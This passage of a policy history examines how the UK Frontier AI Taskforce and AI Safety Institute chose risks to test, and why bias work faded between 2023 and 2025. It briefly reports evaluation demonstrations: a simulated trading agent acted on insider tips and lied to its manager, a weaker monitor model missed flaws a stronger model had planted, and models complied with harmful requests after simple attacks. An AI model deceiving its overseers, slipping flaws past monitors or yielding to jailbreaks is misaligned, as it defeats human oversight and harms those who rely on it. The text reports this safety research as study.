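A virologist would have added nothing to the measure either, yet biological attacks became a priority. The taskforce found its biological expertise outside the research team, among advisers and contractors, and could have found experts on discrimination there too. The measure made such people less likely to get research jobs, but it does not by itself explain why the taskforce had so little of their expertise. It may also have been mostly a way of presenting hires that Hogarth would have made anyway. By May 2024 the institute's headline figure was its number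 of researchers, which was more than 30.

### The eleven partners

The taskforce named six partner organisations on 7 September, three more later in the autumn and another two on 30 October. The table sorts them by subject, which gives a rough idea of where the taskforce was looking for help. It is based on what Hogarth wrote about them in the two reports and on the descriptions of three contracts in Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry members for research*.

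| Partner | Expertise or task | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Tests of whether models can copy themselves and adapt | Loss of control |
| Redwood Research | Work on the same agenda as ARC Evals | Loss of control |
| Apollo Research | Deceptive models and loss of human control | Loss of control |
| Center for AI Safety | Contact with other scientists before the summit | Loss of control |
| RAND | Work on the same agenda as ARC Evals | Misuse (biology) |
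| Gryphon Scientific | Language models as a tool in the life sciences | Misuse (biology) |
| Trail of Bits | Frontier AI and cybersecurity | Misuse (cyber) |
| Faculty | How much models help a novice who wants to do harm | Misuse (general) |
| Advai | Weaknesses in AI systems | Misuse (safeguards) |
| OpenMined | Systems for sharing access to models and data | Research infrastructure |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Social evaluations of frontier models | Societal impacts |

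On this count, the taskforce had five partners for misuse, four for loss of control, one for research infrastructure and one for societal impacts. Only the Collective Intelligence Project was explicitly commissioned to work on social evaluations. Its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the taskforce on secondment, so they may have had more influence than an outside contractor. Their organisation was mainly interested in giving the public a say over new technology, which only partly overlaps with discrimination.

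Several of these placements are debatable. RAND, an American research institute, is under biology because Christopher Mouton, one of the two RAND researchers Hogarth named, was then studying whether chatbots could help someone plan a biological attack. But Hogarth mentioned RAND in the same passage as ARC Evals, which would put it under loss of control. The Center for AI Safety works on many kinds of large-scale risk, and its task was to talk to other scientists. Gryphon's description could refer to the benefits of AI for biology, but the company specialised in biodefence. Advai's work on weaknesses could go under cybersecurity or general reliability.

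Putting those organisations in different categories changes the balance between misuse and loss of control. Social evaluations still have only one partner, unless OpenMined counts because outside researchers could use its software to audit models for bias. The official summary of the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report describes the whole network as covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour, and doesn't mention social evaluations. The count of partners doesn't include the size of their contracts, so it is weak evidence of how the taskforce divided its money.

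The four partners under loss of control came from the AI safety community, while most of those under misuse were the kind of organisation that governments already hire for security work. Faculty had nearly a decade of British government contracts, including one to detect Islamic State propaganda. Advai had grown out of work for the Ministry of Defence, according to Carruthers (2023), in *DSIT (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) and the Frontier AI Taskforce*. Gryphon advised governments on biodefence. An official could have picked these three for their government experience, without any interest in effective altruism.

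### Did the recruits bring the agenda with them?

The evidence that the first researchers and partners shaped the taskforce's priorities is strongest for loss of control. In June, ministers had promised research on AI risks without listing them, and the risks Hogarth described in September were cyber and biological. But he also hired ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether the models could replicate themselves. Paul Christiano, co-founder of its parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, was on the advisory board. Specialists had therefore worked out the question and how to test it before the government took an interest in either. By 30 October, loss of control was one of four subjects the taskforce planned to demonstrate at the summit.

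Critics pointed to wider ties to effective altruism and the AI industry. Byline Times published The Citizens' findings that Krueger had mentored people for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, and had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. That much money normally pays for a research group. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the same movement. The Citizens also noted that DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's company and that Google had given money to Mila. DSIT didn't answer the group's questions about how the taskforce would handle conflicts of interest.

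People from the AI safety community were therefore in a position to influence the programme. But a remit already set on frontier risk may instead have attracted people with the skills for it, and the tasks given to recruits support this explanation. BusinessCloud reported the government's announcement that Gal and Krueger would build a team to investigate risks "such as cyber-attacks", though neither was a cybersecurity specialist. Leung had spent her career on governance and ended up overseeing tests for cyber, biological and chemical misuse. If recruits had continued their old work, the taskforce would have focused more on alignment research and policy.

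Krueger told the University of Cambridge that evaluation was an immature science, and that a new way of prompting a model might reveal dangerous abilities that earlier tests had missed. He supported better evaluations but wanted people to understand their limits. The taskforce made evaluations its central purpose because its mission called for them.

Sunak had a good deal of influence on that mission. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised the heads of the three AI companies at their May meeting by turning a polite conversation about economic opportunities to the risks. He asked why they had signed the extinction statement, which the public would not see for about another week, so the warning may already have influenced him.

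The influence of ministers is harder to separate from that of staff backgrounds in Hogarth's own case. When ministers appointed him, he had just warned in a national newspaper about the destruction of the human race. His background mattered, and it was probably part of the reason they chose him. He then publicly asked for safety researchers and got them. Ministers seem to deserve credit for the general subject and Hogarth's network for much of the detail, especially the early attention to models that escape human control.

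The companies also limited what the taskforce could study. During the summer the government asked them for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, but they refused, and officials settled for testing models through a chat interface, TIME reported. This ruled out most study of the models' internal workings, but researchers could still study discrimination by sending a chatbot the same job application under different names and comparing the answers. The taskforce also had Chowdhury, who knew how to organise that work.

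The advisory board's membership suggests a third reading, in which the taskforce's place inside the state mattered more than anyone's career in AI. Two of the seven initial members, Bengio and Christiano, were AI researchers concerned about safety. Three came from the security establishment: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Clifford was vice-chair and linked the board to the summit. Helen Stokes-Lampard was a practising family doctor whom Hogarth wanted for her knowledge of how people use AI in front-line services.

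Hogarth explained the security appointments by saying that several of the risks concerned national security. The appointments could also have influenced which risks got priority, since officials who deal with hostile states and terrorists will naturally ask how those groups could use a new technology. Safety researchers and intelligence officials had come to AI by very different routes, but both had reasons to care about cyberattacks and engineered diseases, so neither group had to persuade the other to make those subjects top priorities. However, a list of members doesn't show what they advised, and none of the three security officials had an obvious professional reason to ask for tests of whether a model could copy itself.

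No member of the board was a specialist in discrimination or employment. Ministers knew of critics of the emphasis on extreme risk, because the reviewers of the government's discussion paper included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims made for AI. On 19 September, the government also told Parliament that the taskforce's partners would help to assess "major societal risks" as well as national security. In the week that Hogarth announced the board, the Trades Union Congress started its own AI taskforce to draft a law protecting workers, as Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported. The congress's taskforce was recruiting specialists in law, technology, politics and human resources.

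## November 2023: the Bletchley summit and the founding mandate

Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce became the institute a week later, on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That week the government issued or signed four texts on what the new body should do. They are the best record of what ministers publicly wanted from the institute before it began work under its new name.

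The summit's official scope was narrow. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), focused on misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government acknowledged the risks of misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, but thought existing international processes and national policies could best address them. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, similarly told ITPro Today that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7.

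The summit's programme, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 16 October, was a little broader. It had four roundtables on risk: misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. Bias was one of the examples under the last heading.

### Four texts

Sunak announced the institute at the Royal Society in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The next day, a smaller group of governments and nine AI companies agreed to cooperate on testing, as set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The institute's founding paper came out the same day.

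| Text | Harms to society | Misuse and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak's speech | Bias and misinformation, at one end of the range the institute would explore | Chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse; loss of control "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" |
| Bletchley Declaration | Bias mitigation, fairness, privacy and human rights, all "critically important" | "Especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology; "serious, even catastrophic, harm" possible from misuse or problems of control |
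| Testing statement | "Significant societal harms", with no examples | National security and public safety, with no examples |
| Founding paper | Bias, discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects, manipulation and effects on democracy | Cybercrime, biology, chemistry and weapons; models that deceive people, copy themselves or help build stronger models |

Sunak mentioned bias only once, in the sentence that described the institute's job. The government used nearly the same wording about bias and misinformation when it launched the institute, according to Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute*, which suggests the wording was deliberate. Sunak gave far more of the speech to weapons, crime and loss of control, though he said that loss of control was not something to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never happen.

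The Bletchley Declaration affirmed the urgency of addressing bias and welcomed other international bodies' existing efforts, but it planned little new work on the problem. Its joint agenda was for frontier AI, and covered a shared scientific understanding of the risks, national policies and better tools for testing. The Declaration offered some support for research on discrimination, but much more for research on cyberattacks.

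The founding paper is the most specific of the four. In it, the UK government wrote that early evaluations would "likely cover" four unranked areas: dual-use capabilities (those useful for both harmful and harmless purposes), societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The government expected existing harms from AI to increase as its use spread, and wanted to test for them before and after a model's release. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan wrote that some risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious".

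On the day the institute opened, Donelan (2023), the minister responsible for it, wrote to a House of Lords committee. The letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, repeated the founding paper's suggestion of ways to find bias in training data.

Other parts of the founding paper favoured newer dangers. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and discrimination by software was already well known in 2023. The institute would also concentrate on the most advanced systems and examine narrower ones only if they had high potential for harm, so staff would have had to argue for studying an ordinary program that sorts job applicants. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, had objected to this kind of boundary in July. He wrote that "frontier model" was a "moving-target term" that left existing models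 out of regulation and attention, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

### Promises with deadlines

Most of these passages were general statements of concern that staff could choose whether to act on. But two promises from the summit required work by a deadline.

One of the institute's tasks was to test new models before companies released them. In the testing statement, the UK government set the institute a "first milestone" of having its evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs on 8 November that most industry observers expected the new models the following summer. The institute therefore had well under a year to get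 ready.

The agreement was voluntary. Within a week of the summit, Clifford, one of its main organisers, told the committee that companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He also said that governments would test models "for the most extreme risks", leaving out the participants' agreement that tests should also cover capabilities that might cause significant societal harms.

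The other promise was an international report on the science of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The governments wanted it in time for the next summit, in South Korea about six months later. The institute would provide the secretariat. Clifford said that the secretariat would "physically type the report" and that a panel nominated by the participating countries would provide the scientific expertise. The secretariat work probably took more of the officials' time than the researchers'.

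The report has continued under later governments. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) reported that the February 2026 edition covered jobs, human autonomy and the environment as well as malicious use. This particular summit commitment therefore didn't limit anyone to catastrophic risk.

The testing promise favoured work that staff could finish before a model's release. Under the founding paper, researchers might do some of the societal evaluations after release, using incident reports and data on how people used the models. Nobody set a date for that work, so a manager with too few researchers could postpone it without breaking a promise, whereas postponing a cyber evaluation would risk missing the milestone. This difference in timing does not fully explain a neglect of bias, because researchers can check for many kinds of bias before release, as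 the taskforce had just shown.

### The demonstrations

On the summit's first day, the Frontier AI Taskforce gave four ten-minute demonstrations, on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In its second progress report, the taskforce said it hoped these would "raise awareness of frontier AI risk" and of the need for governments to act together before companies built more capable systems.

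Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a demonstration opened each of the roundtables on risk. In the demonstration on societal harm, a model gave less ambitious advice when staff gave it cues that the person asking was working class. Clifford gave no figures and did not name the model. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who appeared with him, said that much of the material for the summit had not gone through peer review.

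This is thin as a scientific finding, but it is relevant to whether the team had the skills to study bias. Only a few months after it was formed, the team had built a working test for bias in a frontier model and shown it to ministers from around the world. If the team later showed little interest in bias, that was probably not because it couldn't measure it.

The demonstrations also make it harder to separate the summit's influence on the institute's priorities from the staff's own. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the demonstrations and a government discussion paper on the risks had led to the testing agreement and the decision to make the taskforce permanent. If he was right, staff helped create the commitments that later governed their work.

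His account cannot be quite right about the institute, because Sunak had announced it six days before anyone saw the demonstrations. Governments tend to settle such declarations before their ministers meet, so ten minutes on the first morning probably did not change the wording much. Any important influence must have come earlier, and there were opportunities for it. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, its staff and the department's summit team had between them held senior meetings with more than 30 countries. Clifford was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board while he prepared the summit.

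However, the taskforce's demonstrations covered more ground than the summit's official scope. If staff had been the main force behind the emphasis on catastrophic risk, their own presentations would probably have been at least as narrow. The government gave a diplomatic reason for limiting the scope, which was to avoid duplicating other forums, and White attributed the choice to Sunak himself. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, published by the American policy institute CSIS, noted that Britain had "considerable license" as host to develop an agenda that suited its national aims.

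Other governments could still refuse to sign. When MPs asked Clifford which points had been hardest to agree, one of the three he named was how far bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. He did not say who had taken which side. The American government had issued an executive order on AI the week of the summit, covering bias as well as national security, and ITPro Today reported that Vice-President Kamala Harris's office had helped to get civil society leaders invited. Pressure from abroad probably widened the summit's agenda, although the published texts are not enough to confirm this.

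The summit is therefore weak evidence that the institute's interest in cyberattacks, biology and loss of control had an outside cause, since British ministers, officials and taskforce staff had all chosen those subjects before the delegates arrived. It better explains why the institute initially concentrated on testing models before release. Britain had promised this testing in front of its allies and the companies, so staff had to do it regardless of who first suggested it.

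### The objection from civil society

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute, and union federations from Europe and the United States. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) gives the letter's main passages.

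The signatories complained that the summit dwelt on "remote 'existential risks'" when people were already being fired by algorithm, treated unfairly when they applied for loans, and subjected to discredited predictive policing. They also complained that the organisers had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" while inviting the companies that built the systems and wanted to shape the rules. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were using automated decisions in ways that exposed people to error and bias.

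Some signatories had held official roles. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* named Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the UK's AI Council, and the Cambridge machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence among the signatories. Lawrence had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, part of the science department, until the government disbanded the board in September. Two months later, the government named the centre in the founding paper as one of the bodies whose work the institute's societal evaluations would build on.

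The government's main reply was that others were dealing with these harms. In its introduction to the summit, it also argued that a useful discussion had to be small, with about 100 participants, and that it was consulting more widely beforehand. Donelan had met a cross-section of civil society groups, and the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK hosted official events. None of the four represented workers or people harmed by AI systems.

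Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the press had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about present risks and those worried about existential ones, and that civil society groups of both kinds had attended. But several of these groups signed a statement during the summit asking governments to give priority to regulating well-established harms, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*.

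The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the roundtables' conclusions, which give the critics some support. The group on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether future ones could escape human oversight, but it thought the possibility serious enough to consider restrictions on development. The group on society, led by the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake, described existing frontier AI as a threat to democracy, civil rights and fairness. It asked for better evaluations with "societal metrics", and the institute promised something similar in its founding paper the next day.

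A week later, members of the Commons committee questioned Clifford and Mian about the government's reply. The chair, Greg Clark, asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, and Clifford said he thought it was. Mian agreed that safety included problems people already faced, but he also spoke of "non-safety issues" that arose when organisations used AI, and said the government would leave those to existing regulators. Clark pointed out that the new American safety institute was to give regulators technical guidance on harmful discrimination by algorithms. When he asked whether the British institute would do anything similar, Mian said it was too early to give a definite answer.

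Clark also doubted how much the rest of government was doing. Mian had cited an official standard for disclosing the algorithms that public bodies used. Clark replied that it was voluntary and had produced only six reports in more than a year, and Mian accepted that more work was needed. The institute therefore could not leave bias to others and assume they were dealing with it adequately.

The open letter was a fair criticism of the summit's official scope, but it came out three days before the founding paper and does not describe the institute's mandate. On paper, the mandate covered more than catastrophic risk. The prime minister, the technology secretary and the founding paper all included bias, and none told staff to put it last. Staff had wide discretion, because the paper described what early evaluations would "likely" cover and set no deadline for the societal work. The mandate therefore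 allowed the institute to narrow its programme but did not require it to, so any later narrowing must have had another cause.

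## 2024: a broad mandate narrows to a few lines of testing

On 5 February 2024, three months after the summit, the institute announced what it would test. In his third progress report, Hogarth named four lines of testing: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Safeguards are the measures developers build into a model to stop it from helping with harmful requests.

These headings were close to the four areas in the founding paper, but some definitions had narrowed. Misuse now meant chemical and biological capabilities and offensive cyber capabilities. Hogarth didn't mention fraud or child sexual abuse, which Sunak had listed in October. Societal impacts meant how interacting with AI affects people, and what they use it for at work and in private. Hogarth didn't mention bias, discrimination or privacy, which the founding paper had included. The work on autonomous systems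 kept its full scope.

The institute gave its reasons four days later, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Staff had chosen areas where the risks were "both significant and plausible" and where they had been able to "establish in-house capability or partner with those that have it". They had consulted industry and academia, and promised to take on other risks as the institute's capacity grew.

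The condition about capability is close to an official admission that the choice of risks depended partly on which staff and contractors were available. With different people, the institute could have met that condition for different risks. But availability doesn't explain why bias was dropped, because staff had already shown they could test for it.

### The career-advice test

The February publication includes two studies of bias that staff had prepared for the Bletchley summit. In one, they repeated an earlier experiment on image generators with newer and more varied models. The pictures were better, but the stereotypes remained. In some cases, a request for "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

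The other was the test that Matt Clifford had described to MPs without giving figures. Staff invented profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and varied their sex or their parents' jobs, which stood in for class. A language model playing the user's friend then recommended a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. Staff tested career advice because bias in it could plausibly affect a user's earnings.

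The gap is very large, although this is a single example and UK AISI stressed that the summit demonstrations were not meant as robust research.

The institute's own staff had built the career-advice test for bias, but the demonstrations of loss of control relied on partners. METR, formerly ARC Evals, contributed an AI agent that planned a phishing attack on a student volunteer but got stuck before finishing it. Apollo Research built a simulated share trader that acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager about it. Redwood Research had a weaker model check a stronger one's code, and about half the time the weaker model missed flaws that the stronger one had planted. On in-house skill alone, the institute had a stronger case for testing bias than loss of control.

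Staff instead planned to build on the bias work by studying how people use AI in practice, with "a particular focus on assessing and quantifying psychological and epistemic impacts". Epistemic impacts are effects on what people believe and how they come to believe it. The institute didn't mention bias when it next described its societal work at length, in October, though the planned research could have continued to cover discrimination.

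### Arrivals and departures

Hogarth announced two new research directors in the report that set out the four lines of testing. Geoffrey Irving was best known for "debate", a proposed method for aligning AI systems more capable than people. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts. David Krueger, who had helped set up the research programme, returned to academia and AI safety advocacy.

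Rumman Chowdhury, whose appointment as a research director Hogarth had announced in October, did not continue in the post. According to Hogarth, she and the institute had agreed to find other ways to collaborate, "in part so that she can continue to focus on her other projects". A week before his statement, the trade association techUK (2024) had still listed her recruitment as part of the institute's progress. She doesn't appear to have given a public account of her own, and the available evidence is too limited to tell whether the institute's agenda had anything to do with her departure.

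Irving best fits the critics' picture of a safety researcher steering the institute, but he arrived too late to be an obvious author of the February plan. Irving (2026) recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind for the institute in December 2023 but didn't officially start until April 2024. In between, he travelled with family, walked around London and worked on a project on interval arithmetic. He may have given informal advice before he started. He also thought at the time that he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy.

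Irving's reputation was useful to the institute before he started work. Hogarth wrote that a potential recruit had doubted in July 2023 whether the taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth now invited researchers who wanted to work with Irving, Summerfield, Leung and Gal to apply. The team-leader vacancies he mentioned were for cyber and safeguards. Irving's name would probably attract more people worried about catastrophic risk than people worried about unfair hiring software.

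It is harder to say whether Summerfield's arrival changed what the societal team studied. The institute announced the emphasis on psychological and epistemic effects in the same publication that named him as leader. A cognitive neuroscientist knows how to measure such effects through experiments on people, and the institute later ran large studies of persuasion. But the founding paper had already included manipulation and psychological effects, so managers may have chosen this research before looking for someone to lead it. By October the team was also considering whether AI could enable crime and "social destabilisation", subjects that seem closer to a government's concerns than to his training in neuroscience.

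The departures of Krueger and Chowdhury suggest that a group of people with similar skills mattered more than any one director in sustaining a subject, although two departures are very little evidence. Krueger was known for work on extinction risk and Chowdhury for work on algorithmic fairness. After they left, the institute expanded its tests for loss of control, while bias disappeared from its published plans. Both subjects should have suffered if each had depended on one senior specialist. But when Krueger left, the institute still had METR, Apollo and Redwood as partners, and Irving was due to join. Chowdhury's nearest allies were probably the two people on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project.

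### The first published results

The institute published its first test results on 20 May 2024, in the week of the second AI summit, in Seoul. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covers five large language models already in public use. Staff replaced the models' names with colours, so outsiders couldn't tell which company's model had done badly.

| Area | Tests | Main results |
|---|---|---|
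| Cyber | 83 puzzles for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 written privately | The best models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles but struggled with the university ones |
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 private questions written by experts | Most models did about as well as experts with PhDs or relevant work experience |
| Autonomous systems | Software tasks that take an expert less than an hour, or between four and 20 hours | Two models finished 20–40% of the short tasks, and none finished a long one |
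| Safeguards | Harmful requests, with and without simple attacks | After an attack, every model tested complied at least once in five tries with almost every request |

The cyber puzzles were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find text hidden in a file or computer system. Staff wrote ten new puzzles in case the models had seen the public ones during training, and the models did about equally well on the new ones. In chemistry and biology, the human experts could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. But there were few experts, and only two answered each question in basic biology.

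Another AI model marked the science answers. It rarely accepted an answer that human markers had rejected, but it often disagreed with them about partly correct ones. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the AI marker scored 0.52 with the humans, who scored 0.8 with each other. In the safeguards tests, most models refused most harmful requests when staff asked directly, though one complied with as many as 28% of the requests in the institute's private set.

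These results have long been out of date, but they are still good evidence of what the institute was working on in its first months. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, and MLex (2025) reported that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology.

The published results include nothing on societal impacts, one of the four lines of testing. Staff wrote only that AI's direct impact on users was also important to study and that they had research "underway". They also described the results as a subset of a larger exercise, so they may have run other tests without publishing them. Summerfield had been appointed only three months earlier, and his planned studies of human participants needed ethical oversight. But the career-advice test needed no participants, and staff could have run it on the same five models. Government Technology's *UK AI Safety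 Institute to expand to San Francisco* quoted Hogarth as saying that the institute wanted to develop better evaluations "with an emphasis on national security related risks".

The published tests of new models had a similar emphasis. The chancellor announced in that year's Budget that the institute had tested a frontier model before its release. In June, Anthropic reported that the institute had tested a near-final version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the testers probably had only shallow access, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned deeper access, but this is only a reasonable guess.

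In November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after Anthropic released it. The test covered biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The UK institute also published a test of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and found that it performed about as well overall as the earlier GPT-4o, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reported.

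Most of the year's testing never became public. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, and explained that the results often contained sensitive material. Some unpublished work may have concerned societal impacts, which they listed among the tests. But secrecy is a poor explanation for publishing so little on bias, because a finding about bias in career advice would not help anyone build a weapon.

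### Tests with a right answer

In October, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained more fully how staff chose what to test. They focused on "critical risks with the greatest potential for harm", on subjects where government had special expertise, and on work that others were not already doing. They also described how hard it was to produce rigorous results in the short time before a company released a model.

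Their solution was to test in stages. Staff would first run automated tests, which took a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and a report. If a model did surprisingly well, they would spend another week or two on tests that needed more human effort. The most serious cases would go to outside experts and possibly to trials with human participants, which could take several weeks. Staff designed and approved all of this before the model arrived so they could start at once.

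A test suits this system if a computer can mark it. The hidden text in a capture-the-flag puzzle is fixed, so a program can check whether the model has found it. A biology question takes more work because an expert has to write a marking guide, but it still has an answer that specialists would accept.

Bias is harder to score because there is no single right career for a teenager who likes French. A program can count how often the advice changes with the parents' jobs, but this doesn't measure the harm, which depends on whether teenagers ask AI for careers advice and follow it. A model that advises teenagers fairly could still be unfair when an employer uses it to sort job applications.

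A test of the model alone can be more informative about misuse. If a model cannot solve high-school hacking puzzles even with good tools, it probably cannot plan an attack on a power station for anyone, so one poor result can rule out many dangerous uses. This works only if the testers draw out the model's full ability, and UK AISI admitted that it still had much work to do on this.

These are good reasons to start with misuse, but not to set bias aside. The institute accepted that its cyber puzzles were educational exercises and might not cover the skills that mattered most. It planned more realistic tasks in response, and it was already running randomised trials in chemistry and biology to measure how much AI helped people. It could have improved the career-advice test similarly, by giving real teenagers advice from different models and seeing what they did with it. Staff put that effort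 into misuse because they thought the possible harm was greater, so the choice depended on a judgement about severity as well as on what was practical.

### Risks that come from deployment

The most detailed outside criticism of the institute's methods came three days before the May results, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024). *Safety first?* is based partly on conversations with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluation or on safety in other industries. Its central objection is that nobody can judge whether an AI system is safe without knowing how people will use it. Regulators can test a drug because they know fairly well who will take it and for what, but a test of GPT-4 gives them little information about an app that another company has built on it.

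The Ada Lovelace Institute also pointed out that small changes to a product can override a model's safety features. A company could therefore give the government one version to test and sell the public another. The institute found existing methods "particularly poorly suited" to assessing AI's effects on minoritised communities, which bears directly on discrimination.

In July 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a longer study, *Under the radar?*, based on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. The researchers reported that people affected by AI had little part in designing the tests, and that existing evaluations seemed to serve companies' needs or academic curiosity more than the public interest. But they also noted that evaluators can use standard question sets and adversarial testing to look for bias in a model, so even these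 critics thought some study of bias was possible without a particular product in mind.

The criticism is persuasive about what a model test can prove, and the institute largely accepted it. Staff had written in May that their results gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". The objection applies to tests for cyberattacks as well as for discrimination, so it doesn't by itself show that the institute had picked the wrong subjects. The Ada Lovelace Institute agreed that laboratory tests were valuable, but wanted the AI Safety Institute to also test products in use, together with the regulators for each sector. It suggested starting with Red Box, an AI tool that the government was trialling with its own officials.

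Some of its other proposals required changes to the law, which only ministers and Parliament could make. It called for a legal right to inspect models and training data, and to block dangerous releases. It cited reports that three of the four main developers had not given the institute the early access it had asked for, whereas Hogarth wrote that month of "real engagement" from the companies. But staff could study a government tool without any company's permission, so their weak legal position only partly explains why their work was so narrow.

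Hogarth made a similar point in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, on the day the results came out. He wrote that "many of the risks from AI won't be inherent to the model" but would come from how people deployed it. The institute responded by paying outside researchers to study the problem. On 22 May, Michelle Donelan announced grants for research on protecting society from risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. The programme was worth £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*.

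Summerfield led the programme with Shahar Avin, who was on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to CSER's *Shahar Avin leads new grant programme AI safety*. Avin's role is slight evidence against a simple version of the staff explanation, because he came from one of the best-known centres of the AI safety community yet helped run the part of the institute's work that went beyond the models themselves. Still, the government's examples of what to study were mostly about deception and attacks, and didn't include discrimination.

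### Before and after the July election

Sunak and Donelan, who had both included bias in the institute's job in 2023, were still in office when bias disappeared from its plans. No minister had publicly changed the mandate between November and February, so on the published record, the institute made a choice that ministers had left open. Ministers may have given private instructions, and staff who remembered how much of Sunak's speech was about weapons and cyberattacks could reasonably have thought they were following his priorities.

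Labour won the election in July, and Peter Kyle became technology secretary. In October he opened the first phase of the grants, worth £4 million, with up to £200,000 for each of about 20 projects. Quinn reports in *UK Gov Scheme Launched to Boost AI Safety Research* that Kyle said his focus was on speeding up the adoption of AI. The four lines of testing stayed the same. In November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute particularly focused on "the gravest of risks", and they put impacts on society last in their list of tests. The change of ministers made no visible difference to the programme that year, perhaps because the new government agreed with the old one.

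The Bletchley promise of testing before release, with its deadline, had more effect on the February plan than the Seoul summit, which took place three months later. At Seoul, governments agreed that frontier models should not have certain dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and singled out chemical and biological weapons and the ability to escape human oversight. By then the institute's staff were helping to shape such agreements. Irving recalled that in his first few days he had to check the technical details in the wording of the Seoul commitments.

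Evidence about the models also had some influence. Before the Bletchley summit, staff compared language models released between 2021 and 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. That was a good reason to keep monitoring the models' knowledge of biology. But evidence alone doesn't explain the choice, because staff also had a striking result on class bias from the same months and pursued only the biology further.

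The events of 2024 therefore best fit a decision by the institute's own leaders, who had a deadline and close ties to the security services. Their backgrounds probably mattered most because of the skills and partners available to them. A team of career civil servants with the same deadline and security advisers might well have chosen to focus on cyberattacks and biological weapons too, but they seem much less likely to have thought of testing whether a model could copy itself.

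## February 2025: ministers rule out bias and rename the institute

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. He also ruled out work on bias, which Conservative ministers had made part of the institute's job in 2023.

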